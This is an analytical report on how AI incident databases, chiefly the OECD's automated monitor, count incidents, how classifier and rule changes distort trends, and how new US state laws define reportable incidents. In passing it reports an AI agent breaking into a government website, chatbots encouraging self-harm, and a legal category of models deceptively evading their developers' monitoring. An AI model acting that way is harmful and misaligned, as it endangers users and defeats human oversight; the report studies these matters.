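The software collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that any later article is likely to become a separate event, so a deepfake scam could produce one entry when the victim goes to the police, another when the police arrest someone and a third at the trial. On November 10, 2026, the front page of the OECD's *AIM* listed Australia's decision to create an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June. The software classed the decision as an incident because the break-in had caused harm.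 The editors of the AI Incident Database would normally add such a story to the break-in's existing entry.

Duplicates can also appear on the same day. On December 1, 2026, the OECD's *AIM* had one entry for an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks and another that combined attacks in Canada with a British test of OpenAI's models. The test took place on a simulated network, but the software listed it as an example of actual harm.

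### The definitions of May 2024

The written definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
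- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. Perset and Aranda put near misses in this category, whereas the AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident. Perset and Aranda also include AI-related risks that could lead to incidents, so a warning can qualify even if no AI system has done anything unusual. One example is OECD's *Yoshua Bengio Warns of Uncontrollable AI Dangers* (2024), an entry about a prominent AI researcher's warning.

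"Indirectly" and "plausibly" leave a lot to judgement. The monitor publishes a machine-written explanation for each label, so readers can see how the models apply these words. The examples below are from the monitor's front page in May and December 2026.

| Event | Label |
|---|---|
| The Nigerian army warns of AI-generated images and false biographies of its officers | Incident |
| The Bangladeshi army warns of AI-generated falsehoods about the army | Hazard |
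| Bank staff and police in Taiwan stop an 81-year-old man from paying a scammer who used AI-generated photos | Incident |
| A Japanese railway company plans to test driverless buses | Hazard |
| Nvidia and SpaceX plan to put an AI data centre into orbit | Hazard |

The two armies issued very similar warnings. According to the explanation for Nigeria, misleading the public counts as harm that has already happened, while according to the one for Bangladesh, there is no confirmed harm. Either reading is defensible, but the choice affects any chart that includes only incidents.

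The Taiwanese case looks like a plain mistake. OECD's *AIM* records that the man lost no money but classifies the event as an incident on the grounds that AI played a direct role in the attempt. Under the written definition, it is a near miss and therefore a hazard.

The bus test, which the OECD's *AIM* listed in May, involved no accident or malfunction. If every planned use of a potentially dangerous technology can count as a hazard, the number of recorded hazards will rise as companies announce more products, whether or not those products are safe.

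### The switch of November 2024

The monitor began in 2023, before the OECD had settled on these definitions. *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, 2024), a Slovenian paper by researchers who helped build the monitor, describes the earlier version. Machine-learning models classified events using the titles, summaries and opening paragraphs of news articles. One result was a report that Apple was developing an "AI personality" to replace its assistant Siri, which seems more like product news than an incident or a hazard.

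The amount of news going into the monitor may also have changed. When the OECD launched the monitor, it said the system scanned 150,000 news sources and collected more than a million stories a day. It now gives the figure as 150,000 articles a day. One of these descriptions may confuse sources with articles. If both are right, the monitor takes in far fewer articles than it did at launch, which would lower the share of events it captures (c in the counting identity).

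Grobelnik and colleagues reported that by the end of August 2024 the monitor had 12,883 incidents and hazards dating back to 2014. The later totals in this table come from the monitor's front page, which counts incidents and hazards together.

| Date | Entries | Average increase per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2024 | 12,883 | |
| February 27, 2026 | 13,664 | 1.4 |
| May 9, 2026 | 14,783 | 16 |
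| November 10, 2026 | 18,935 | 22 |
| December 6, 2026 | 19,672 | 28 |

The total in the OECD's *AIM* rose by only 781 in the 18 months to February 2026. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put additions at about 330 a month in 2025. At that rate, *AIM* would have gained about 5,900 entries over the 18 months, so around 5,200 others must have disappeared. This estimate is rough because the rate may have differed in other months. Some of the missing entries were probably duplicates that the OECD merged, and others may have failed the new test.

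It is unclear whether the reclassification is finished. In December 2026 the OECD still described it as "currently" under way, but it had used the same wording in September 2025 and may not have updated the text. The steady increase since February 2026 suggests that most of the removals had happened by then, though new entries could be masking later removals.

### Charts from before and after

The chart that Grobelnik and colleagues published in October 2024 peaked in February 2024, and its most recent month had fewer incidents and hazards than the previous month or quarter. The OECD nevertheless continued to describe a strong long-term rise. Its *AI Incidents* (2024), which describes a conference session held a month after the switch, refers to a "sharp increase since 2022".

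The *AI Index Report 2026* charts the reclassified data from 2020 to January 2026. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, and a six-month average of 326. If those six months end with January, the other five averaged about 304, and January was 43% above that. A single month that high could reflect a few heavily reported topics, so the average is a better guide to the recent level.

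The two charts can't show how the total for a particular month changed, because the earlier one combines incidents with hazards, while the Index chart includes only incidents. Neither gives a figure for February 2024, but the reclassified series in the Index chart peaks at 435 incidents in a later month, so its February count is lower than that.

Reporting delay is a much smaller problem here than in the AI Incident Database, because the monitor processes events within four days. The January peak is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of incomplete recent data. The data for the months before November 2024 are more uncertain, because they may mix old and new classifications.

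### Recoding only the accepted events

Finishing the reclassification might not make the series consistent either. According to its methodology, the OECD is reannotating the incidents and hazards it had already collected. The methodology doesn't mention the events that the earlier software rejected, and unless the language models review those too, they can only remove old entries.

Suppose 100 events a month meet the new rule, both before and after the switch. The old software found 70 of them and also accepted 60 events that don't meet the rule, for a total of 130 entries a month. The language models find all 100 and accept nothing else.

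| Old entries reclassified | Month before the switch | Month after | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 100 | −23% |
| Half | 100 | 100 | none |
| All | 70 | 100 | +43% |

As reclassification proceeds, the trend first shows a false fall and then a false rise. The series is right halfway through only because the two errors happen to cancel out. To fix this, the OECD would need to run the new models on all the older events tagged with AI concepts, including those it rejected the first time. Event Registry may still have those events, so this could be much easier than the search for missing terrorism records from 1993.

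The effect could go in either direction. If many old months still have their original labels, they probably contain too many entries, which would make recent growth look too slow. If the OECD has reclassified all the records on file but no others, those months may contain too few entries, which would make growth look too fast.

### When a new model changes the definition

The monitor still uses the definitions published in May 2024, but a model applies them. The model's decisions depend on its training and on the prompt, the written instructions that the OECD gives it. If the OECD added a line telling the model to accept a planned product as a hazard only when a source identifies a specific danger, the Japanese bus test would probably no longer qualify, although the definition would be the same. Replacing the model can have a similar effect, because two models may classify the same event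 differently even with identical prompts.

The system has changed at least once since November 2024. The OECD says the current steps have been in use since then, but they use o3-mini, which OpenAI did not release until January 2025. The classification categories also seem to have grown. The methodology lists incidents, hazards and unrelated events, but by February 2026 the explanations on the front page also referred to "complementary information", such as updates on earlier events, and by November to "beneficial use". In December the OECD still named GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini as its models. Since the list of categories is out of date, the list of models may be as well.

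To see how much a new model or prompt could matter, suppose that 10 of the 1,000 events screened each day are true incidents, and the models correctly accept all 10. The number of entries then depends on how many of the other 990 they wrongly accept:

entries per day = 10 + 990 × share wrongly accepted

| Share wrongly accepted | True incidents | False entries | Total per day | Events classified correctly |
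|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | about 5 | about 15 | 99.5% |
| 2% | 10 | about 20 | about 30 | 98% |

The change adds about 15 false entries a day, or 450 a month. The total doubles, and two thirds of the entries are wrong, even though the models still classify 98% of events correctly. Missed incidents change the count much less. If the models found only nine of the 10 true incidents each day, the daily count would fall by one.

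Using two models in succession should reduce false entries, because both must accept an event. If each wrongly accepted 10% of unrelated events, and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would be accepted by both. But GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o come from the same company and apply the same definitions, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The vote among articles is a further check, though the same models classify the articles.

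The methodology gives no error rates for the old or the new system. The AI Incident Database is testing its own language-model tool and reports that the tool's severity ratings sometimes differ widely from human ones. The OECD could measure the effect of its switch by having people label a random sample of events and running both systems on it. The sample would need to include many rejected events, because checking only published entries would not reveal the incidents each system missed.

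The OECD gives two averages for the monitor, 10 and 30 entries a day, so even its normal output is uncertain. The lower figure is close to the 330 a month reported for 2025, and the higher one fits the growth in the total in late 2026. However, the OECD had already given both figures in September 2025, so the higher one is not simply a newer average. It might be the number before the software groups similar events.

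Between spring and late 2026, the average daily increase rose from 16 to 28. AI-related harm and the number of warnings about it may well have grown over that period, but the categories also changed. A "beneficial use" category should, if anything, remove entries, so it can't explain the rise by itself, but the OECD could have changed the prompt or the model at the same time. The published totals aren't enough to determine which of these causes mattered most.

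### Shares of media coverage

The monitor's front page can also show incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news. The OECD says there that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". Another OECD page, *AI Incidents*, still describes an "exponential increase". Both could be true if other AI news has grown faster than news of incidents.

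Unlike a raw count, a share removes some of the effect of press interest, which is part of c in the counting identity. If newspapers double their coverage of everything to do with AI, the number of recorded incidents may double, but their share of AI news will stay the same.

Reporting incidents as a share of AI news events doesn't remove the effect of exposure, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. A chatbot can gain millions of users without many more articles about it, while a new product can get thousands of articles before anyone has used it. Suppose there are always 10 true incidents a day and the models wrongly classify 2% of other AI events as incidents. If product launches and stock market news double the number of AI events from 1,000 to 2,000 a day, the incident count rises from about 30 to 50 because there are more unrelated events to misclassify,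 while the share falls from 3% to 2.5%. Readers could conclude from the count that harm is growing, or from the share that AI is getting safer, although the number of true incidents hasn't changed.

Measuring incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news also doesn't correct for a change of language model. If a new model accepts twice as many events, the number of incidents and hazards doubles while the total amount of AI news stays the same, so the share doubles too.

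OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares topics by their share of coverage. It sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds increasing, intermittent and declining patterns in their shares. Shares are a reasonable way to study media attention, and they are less sensitive to a new classifier than the raw count if it affects all themes about equally. A stricter rule for hazards would affect themes unequally, because it would remove more entries from those that consist mostly of warnings.

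A problem's share of entries can fall even when the problem isn't getting smaller. Suppose the monitor has 100 entries about privacy and 100 about deepfakes one year, then 120 and 380 the next. Privacy falls from 50% of the total to 24%, even though it has 20% more entries. As one theme takes up more of the news, the others will seem to decline.

The OECD has also changed how it describes the monitor. In May 2026 the front page called it an automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources. By November the OECD was calling it a "media discourse monitor", which more accurately describes what its charts measure.

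## How the cases compare and how a broken series can be repaired

Only three of the eight record-keepers in the table below measured how much a new rule had changed their count. All three were counting illness, deaths or road injuries.

| Case | What changed | Effect on the count | Old records recoded? | Effect measured? | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS, United States, 1993 | Wider definition | Up | No, but CDC estimated an adjusted trend | Yes | Readers, roughly, from the published split by criterion |
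| COVID-19 deaths, England, 2020 | 28-day limit | Down | Yes, all | Yes, exactly | Anyone, from the parallel series |
| Serious road injuries, Great Britain, from about 2015 | Software assigns severity | Up | Mostly estimated | Yes, with a model | Analysts, from recorded and adjusted figures |
| Cyber incidents, US agencies, 2016 | Failed attacks and paper records left out | Down | No | No | Nobody, from published data |
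| Automated-driving crashes, United States, 2025 | Many minor crashes exempt | Down | No | Only roughly, by outsiders | Researchers, in part, from public crash files |
| AI Incident Database | Editors' detailed rules | Unknown | Some, case by case | No | Anyone willing to compare snapshots and reread entries |
| Stanford AI Index, 2024 | Different source database | Down | Yes, the new source covers all years | No | Readers, in part, from older editions |
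| OECD monitor, 2024 | Language models replaced older software | Probably down | Yes, perhaps incompletely | No published figure | Only the OECD |

The three successes depended on data that AI databases mostly lack. England had the dates of tests and deaths, CDC knew how quickly people with low CD4 counts fell ill, and British statisticians could compare police forces that had switched systems with forces that hadn't. China had no such records for its earliest COVID-19 cases, so researchers could estimate their number only within a very wide range.

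A second count whose counting rule has stayed the same also helps. Road deaths and death certificates served this purpose in the British cases, and crashes with injuries or airbag deployments serve it fairly well for automated driving. Nobody keeps an equivalent for AI incidents in general. One AI database is a poor check on another, as *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found by comparing two of them. On May 5, 2024, AIAAIC listed 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database listed 657, and only six of their data fields matched. Both also rely on the press, so a surge in news coverage would raise both counts and look like confirmation of a real increase.

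### Coding the same records twice

Dual coding is the most direct repair. Coders classify one set of records under both rules and divide the results:

ratio = incidents under the new rule ÷ incidents under the old rule

Suppose a database has 500 reports from its last year under the old rule. They yield 200 incidents under the old rule and 250 under the new one, a ratio of 1.25. The published total goes from 200 that year to 300 the next year under the new rule, an apparent rise of 50%. Dividing 300 by 1.25 gives 240 incidents under the old rule, so the comparable rise is 20%.

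Multiplying the older total by 1.25 gives the same growth rate, from 250 to 300. This method is safer because the editors counted the 250, whereas the 240 is correct only if the ratio still held a year later.

A new rule can change which incidents are counted and still give a ratio of 1. If it removes 60 of the 200 old incidents and admits 60 others, the total stays at 200, although 30% of the entries are different. Editors should therefore publish the additions and removals separately.

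### Causes of death under ICD-9 and ICD-10

Statisticians have long used this method for causes of death. Countries code death certificates with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and each revision moves some deaths from one category to another. The United States adopted the tenth revision, ICD-10, for deaths from 1999 onwards. In *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) measured the effect by taking deaths from 1996 that already had ICD-9 codes and coding them again under ICD-10.

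They recoded 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%. Software coded most of the records but rejected about a fifth of them, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of those by hand. Deaths from septicemia, a severe blood infection, rose from 17,791 under the old codes to 21,258 under the new ones, a ratio of 1.19. Deaths from viral hepatitis fell from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.83.

The final ratios in CDC's *Comparability ratio* range from 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia to 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease. Pneumonia often follows another illness, and under the new rules coders had to treat it as a consequence of many more conditions than before. Without adjustment by the ratio, deaths from influenza and pneumonia would have appeared to fall by about 30% in 1999 even if the actual number had stayed the same.

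The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* uses the septicemia ratio to adjust the state's 1998 septicemia deaths to 379, almost the same as the 376 recorded in 1999. The unadjusted 1998 figure works out at about 318, so the raw counts would have shown an 18% rise. The department gives the 379 a margin of about four deaths either way, which covers uncertainty in the ratio but not chance variation. Chance could easily move a yearly count of this size by 30 or more. The adjusted figures show no sign of a real increase, whichever margin is used.

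The missing fifth of the records could have biased the ratios, since the software was more likely to reject unusual deaths. The bias seems to have been small for common causes. The ratio for heart disease, for example, changed only from 0.9858 in the preliminary results to 0.9852 in the final ones. For some rare causes, Anderson and colleagues published no ratio because they had too few recoded deaths.

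The new list of causes also separated accidents from adverse effects, which the old list had combined. A simple comparison would have mixed the effect of the coding rules with the effect of a narrower category, so Anderson and colleagues first rebuilt the new categories from ICD-9 codes. An AI database that changed its definition of an incident and its list of harm types at the same time would need to rebuild its categories in the same way.

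### When the mix of events changes

A single ratio can mislead if the new rule affects some types of event more than others. For example, CDC warns that its national ratios may not suit particular age groups, because people of different ages tend to die of different causes.

Suppose the new rule in the invented database admits more deepfakes but no more incidents of any other kind. The old rule counted 200 incidents, of which 100 were deepfakes. The new rule counts 150 deepfakes and the same 100 others, so the ratio of new count to old is 1.5 for deepfakes, 1 for everything else and 1.25 overall. The editors want to back-cast an earlier year, when deepfakes were rare.

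| | Old rule | Overall ratio | Separate ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year: deepfakes | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Earlier year: other incidents | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Earlier year: total | 100 | 125 | 110 |
| Dual-coded year: total | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| Growth between the two years | +100% | +100% | +127% |

The overall ratio overstates the earlier total because it adds 20 non-deepfake incidents that would not have counted under the new rule. It therefore understates growth, which was 127% under that rule. If deepfakes had been declining, the ratio would have overstated growth.

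Calculating a separate ratio for each type of incident requires enough records of that type. If a new rule adds 50 incidents to 200, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.18 to 1.32 because of chance alone. If it adds five to 20, the range is about 1.03 to 1.47, which is too wide to be very useful. A database with a few hundred incidents a year could probably support separate ratios for only three or four broad types.

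Even with accurate ratios, an analyst still has to choose which rule to use. Suppose the 300 incidents in the year after the change were 225 deepfakes and 75 others. The old rule would have counted 150 deepfakes and 75 others, or 225 in all. The total therefore rose 12.5% under the old rule and 20% under the new one. Both figures are correct, but they differ because the new rule counts more of the deepfakes, which were the category that was growing.

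### Estimating the effect from the totals alone

If nobody has coded any records twice, analysts can look for a jump in the monthly totals. They fit a regression with a step at the date of the change:

ln(count in month t) = a + g × t + s × D

Here a sets the starting level, g is the monthly growth rate, and D is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The logarithm turns steady percentage growth into a straight line, and s is the size of the step in that line. For example, if the trend before the change predicts 40 incidents for January and the trend after it starts at 50, s is ln(50 ÷ 40), or about 0.22. The new rule therefore appears to have multiplied the count by 1.25, so dividing the later months by 1.25 removes the jump.

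However, s also includes the effect of everything else that changed in the same month. Suppose a database had widened its rule in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and its count had risen by half. The new rule might have caused the whole increase. Or the rule might have multiplied the count by 1.25 and ChatGPT by 1.2, which together also give 1.5. Both explanations predict the same totals, so collecting more months of data can't distinguish them. Adding a second step for ChatGPT can't either, because both steps would start in the same month.

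Analysts can sometimes get around this by using a type of incident that the new rule did not affect. If those incidents rose by 20% while the rest rose by 50%, the rule would seem to account for a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25. But this works only if the real event affects both types in the same way. Injuries from factory robots would be a bad choice, since ChatGPT presumably had little effect on them.

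A regression can also detect only a step change, not gradual reinterpretation or piecemeal recoding. The OECD made its switch in November 2024, but the reclassification has since altered data for earlier months. A step fitted to the current series would therefore not measure the effect of the switch.

### What databases should publish

Much of this estimation would be unnecessary if databases published more when they changed a rule. Every version of the rule should have a number and a start date, and every record should show which version it was admitted under. The numbering has to cover the editors' guidance as well as the short definition. For an automated monitor, it also has to cover the model and its prompt.

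Outsiders can compare dated snapshots of a database to see which records have changed. Agarwal and Nene report that the AI Incident Database offers weekly snapshots in three file formats. AIAAIC shared its data as an online spreadsheet and gave only premium members access to its data on harm. Since a snapshot doesn't show why an entry disappeared, a database also needs a change log. For example, editors might note in the log that they count blocked voice-cloning frauds from January 1, 2027, that they have not recoded earlier records, and that the change raised the count in a test sample from 200 to 250.

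The numbers for that entry would come from an overlap period when editors apply both rules to new reports. Doing this for every report for a year would be a lot of work for a small team, but a random sample of a few hundred would give a reasonable overall ratio, provided it included reports that the old rule rejected. An automated monitor could run both versions on everything if the old model was still available.

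A fixed core category protects against unannounced changes. It could consist of, say, deaths and hospital admissions in which a source implicates an AI system, counted under a rule that stays the same even if the main definition changes. However, the category may become less representative, as the 1987 list of AIDS illnesses did. A database that relied only on deaths and hospital admissions would miss nearly all harm from deepfakes.

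Agarwal and Nene also recommend regular audits for misclassified entries. One of their examples is an AIAAIC entry about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions, which doesn't meet the OECD's definition of an incident. Audits could also detect drift in how editors apply a definition. Each year, editors could review the same 100 old reports without seeing the earlier decisions. If they accepted 40 one year and 46 the next, they would be accepting 15% more reports under the same written rule. Editors might remember some of the reports, so new editors or a rotating sample would make the test more reliable.

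### Reporting duties under new laws

Governments have begun to require companies to report serious AI incidents. The resulting counts will have written legal definitions and known start dates, an improvement on most existing data.

| Law | Reporting duty starts | Who must report | What they must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2026 in the original text | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days |
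| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU law covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, with guidance in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which would also delay a full EU incident series.

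Illinois is the third state to adopt much the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They also share a definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

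- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

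A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Most entries in the AI Incident Database would fall far short of this definition. For example, a deepfake fraud, a wrongful arrest or a court filing with invented citations would not normally qualify.

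Only the last part of the definition can be met without harm to people or property, and the number of reports under it will depend heavily on how closely developers watch their models. A company that improves its monitoring could report more deception even if its models had become no more deceptive.

The EU definition is wider but less precise. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious harm to a person's health". Companies and regulators will have to settle on one in practice, and the incident count may change as they do.

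Gomez and colleagues also found that neither the EU law nor California's combines many small harms into one reportable incident. They cite the chatbot Grok, which generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak of a deepfake episode. Each image might fall below a severity threshold, but together they caused serious harm. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. If AI regulators later adopted a similar rule, it would change what counts as one incident and break the series.

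New York revised its law before reporting began, so the revision causes no break in the data. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state now defines a "large" developer by revenue instead of computing power, and has delayed enforcement until January 2027. Later changes could be more disruptive. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's Department of Technology can advise the legislature to change which companies SB 53 covers. A lower computing threshold would add new companies and their incidents to the data.

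### Why the first legal totals will stand alone

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the state's first yearly report on critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027. New York's reports start in January 2028, and Illinois must produce its first by January 2029.

Adding these totals to a series based on news reports would create a false trend. If California's first report listed three incidents, for example, placing that figure after the AI Incident Database's 362 for 2025 would show a 99% fall. To calculate a conversion ratio, coders would have to apply both rules to the same records. Outsiders won't have those records, because all three states exempt incident reports from public records laws, and New York and Illinois will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. Companies may also report events that journalists never hear about.

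The state totals can't simply be added together either. A developer that operates in all three states may have to report one event three times, and readers would have no way to find the duplicates in anonymised totals. US crash data had the same problem with reports from carmakers and their suppliers, but NHTSA gives those reports a shared identifier.

Each state's own trend will also need care. The yearly reports cover incidents that officials have reviewed since the previous report, regardless of when they happened, so a backlog could move incidents from one year's total to the next. Cal OES invites reports from the public as well as from developers on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Under all three laws, officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. If they reviewed more public reports in the second year, the total could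 rise with no increase in harm.

A future federal rule could also lower the count in Illinois. The state's law lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require them to tell Illinois about incidents. New York has a similar option but requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

State officials will hold the individual reports, so they could avoid most of these problems. They could publish totals by date of incident and by which part of the definition the incident met, separate developers' reports from the public's, and agree on a shared identifier for events reported in more than one state. Because so few companies are covered, some of that detail might reveal which developer had the incident, so officials may have to combine several years of data before publishing it.

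## What incident data show about whether AI harms are rising

"AI harms are rising" can mean that databases record more incidents, that more harm occurs, or that each use of AI does more harm. The growth in recorded incidents is well established. Total harm from robotaxi crashes has clearly risen, mainly because robotaxis drive far more miles, and total harm from AI-assisted fraud has probably risen too. Most of the few published estimates show harm per use falling, but several rely on AI companies' own figures.

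| Claim | In the counting identity | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Databases record more incidents | N rises | Totals of the same age under one counting rule |
| More harm occurs | E × h rises | A count with stable coverage, or a correction for changes in coverage |
| Each use is more harmful | h rises | The same, plus a measure of use |

People who seem to disagree about the trend are often making different claims, which could all be right. The *AI Index Report 2026* describes a sharp and consistent rise in recorded incidents in two databases. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reports that Atherton attributes part of the rise in the AI Incident Database to closer media scrutiny. Atherton also says that journalists report only a fraction of the harm people experience, so press attention may be speeding up the growth of a total that is still far too low. Mengesha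 and colleagues hold that raw counts can't support either of the stronger claims because they also reflect use and reporting.

This distinction is easily lost in public discussion. In 2026 Atherton wrote in a blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that four days later a Guardian headline said a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

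### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues start with a "monitoring question" that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports. Without one, they combine partial sources or ask experts for a range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. Incident databases usually provide only a minimum estimate.

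The change in harm per use is the growth in harm divided by the growth in exposure. Harm per use and exposure can each rise or fall, so there are four possible trajectories.

| Exposure | Harm per use | Trajectory | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating | Urgent investigation and possibly regulation |
| Rising | Falling | Mitigating | Continued monitoring |
| Falling | Rising | Concentrating | Protection for those still exposed |
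| Falling | Falling | Receding | Perhaps nothing more |

If either trend is too uncertain, the question is "unclassifiable". To judge this, the analyst gives each estimate a margin of error. A factor of two, for example, means the true value probably lies between half and double the estimate. Software draws many random values within those margins and calculates a percentage weight for each trajectory. Because the margins are the analyst's judgement, these percentages look more exact than they are.

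The label "mitigating" is slightly misleading, because if use triples while harm per use halves, total harm still rises by 50%. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading the label alongside the underlying estimates.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study covers conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, included a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

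The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, representing two harms. For 2025 it had 12, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three described general patterns. Two of the entries on general patterns accounted for nearly all the harms: an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot personas designed to promote harm. Depending on what is counted, the rise from 2024 to 2025 was threefold (individual cases), sixfold (entries) or at least 5,000-fold (harms).

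The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on company data instead. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all US chatbot users. They estimated that there were 34 million of these users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. For the share of bad responses they used OpenAI's tests of successive models, which gave roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

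| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

They conclude that absolute harm increased but that chatbots became safer per use. They classify the trajectory as "mitigating" with medium confidence, giving that label a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

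The estimated fall in harm per use is based entirely on OpenAI's tests. These used deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, though this wouldn't affect the trend if the overestimate were proportionally the same throughout. A bigger concern is that better test results may not carry over to real conversations, since several of the best-known suicides followed thousands of messages. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. Many of those suicides involved teenagers, who often use companion chatbots designed to agree with them, and the risk to teenagers could have risen while the average fell.

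The yearly totals also obscure a reversal. Under the study's assumptions, chatbots gave about 31,000 harmful responses a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and about 29,000 in December 2025. Someone comparing only the first and last of these months would conclude that total harm had hardly changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses this kind of rise and fall within a period.

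### A check against mandatory crash reports

For most harms, nobody can test whether a news-based database shows the correct trend. Autonomous vehicles are an exception because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year.

Abraham and colleagues borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic monitoring. They defined six, including "rapid expansion" for incidents that are increasing and "endemic and unmitigated" for a level that stays high. They sorted each month into a phase twice, once from the AI Incident Database and once from California's collision reports, and compared the results for January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper counts 85 months, although those dates span 74.)

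The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some phases are more common than others, so even two unrelated series would have matched in about 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.062 is very poor. Nearly two thirds of the mismatches were unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months, while California's data have no such months. But in the other 39 months, the phases matched only 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The monthly counts were weakly correlated (0.123), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for reporting delay did not strengthen the correlation much.

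This is strong evidence against inferring phases directly from the database, though the test may be slightly unfair. The database includes crashes outside California and some Tesla crashes in which a human was supervising, while most collisions in California's files never make the news. A database could therefore track serious crashes well and still fail this test.

Abraham and colleagues also calculated incidents per million miles for December 2020 to November 2024. This rate fell while the number of incidents in the database stayed flat. They took this as a sign that growing use rather than growing danger explains the number of incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

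The researchers argue that experts can learn more from the same entries than a statistical model can. By reading the reports, they identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its withdrawal after a serious crash in October 2023. They deliberately did not use company safety reports, but they already knew the industry's history, so it is hard to say how much they relied on hindsight.

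For deepfakes, which have no source of mandatory reports, the model showed a lasting jump in recorded incidents in March 2022. It adjusted for Google searches and for the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It did not adjust for the database's new definition and rapid growth in 2022, which may explain part of the jump.

### Trends by type of harm

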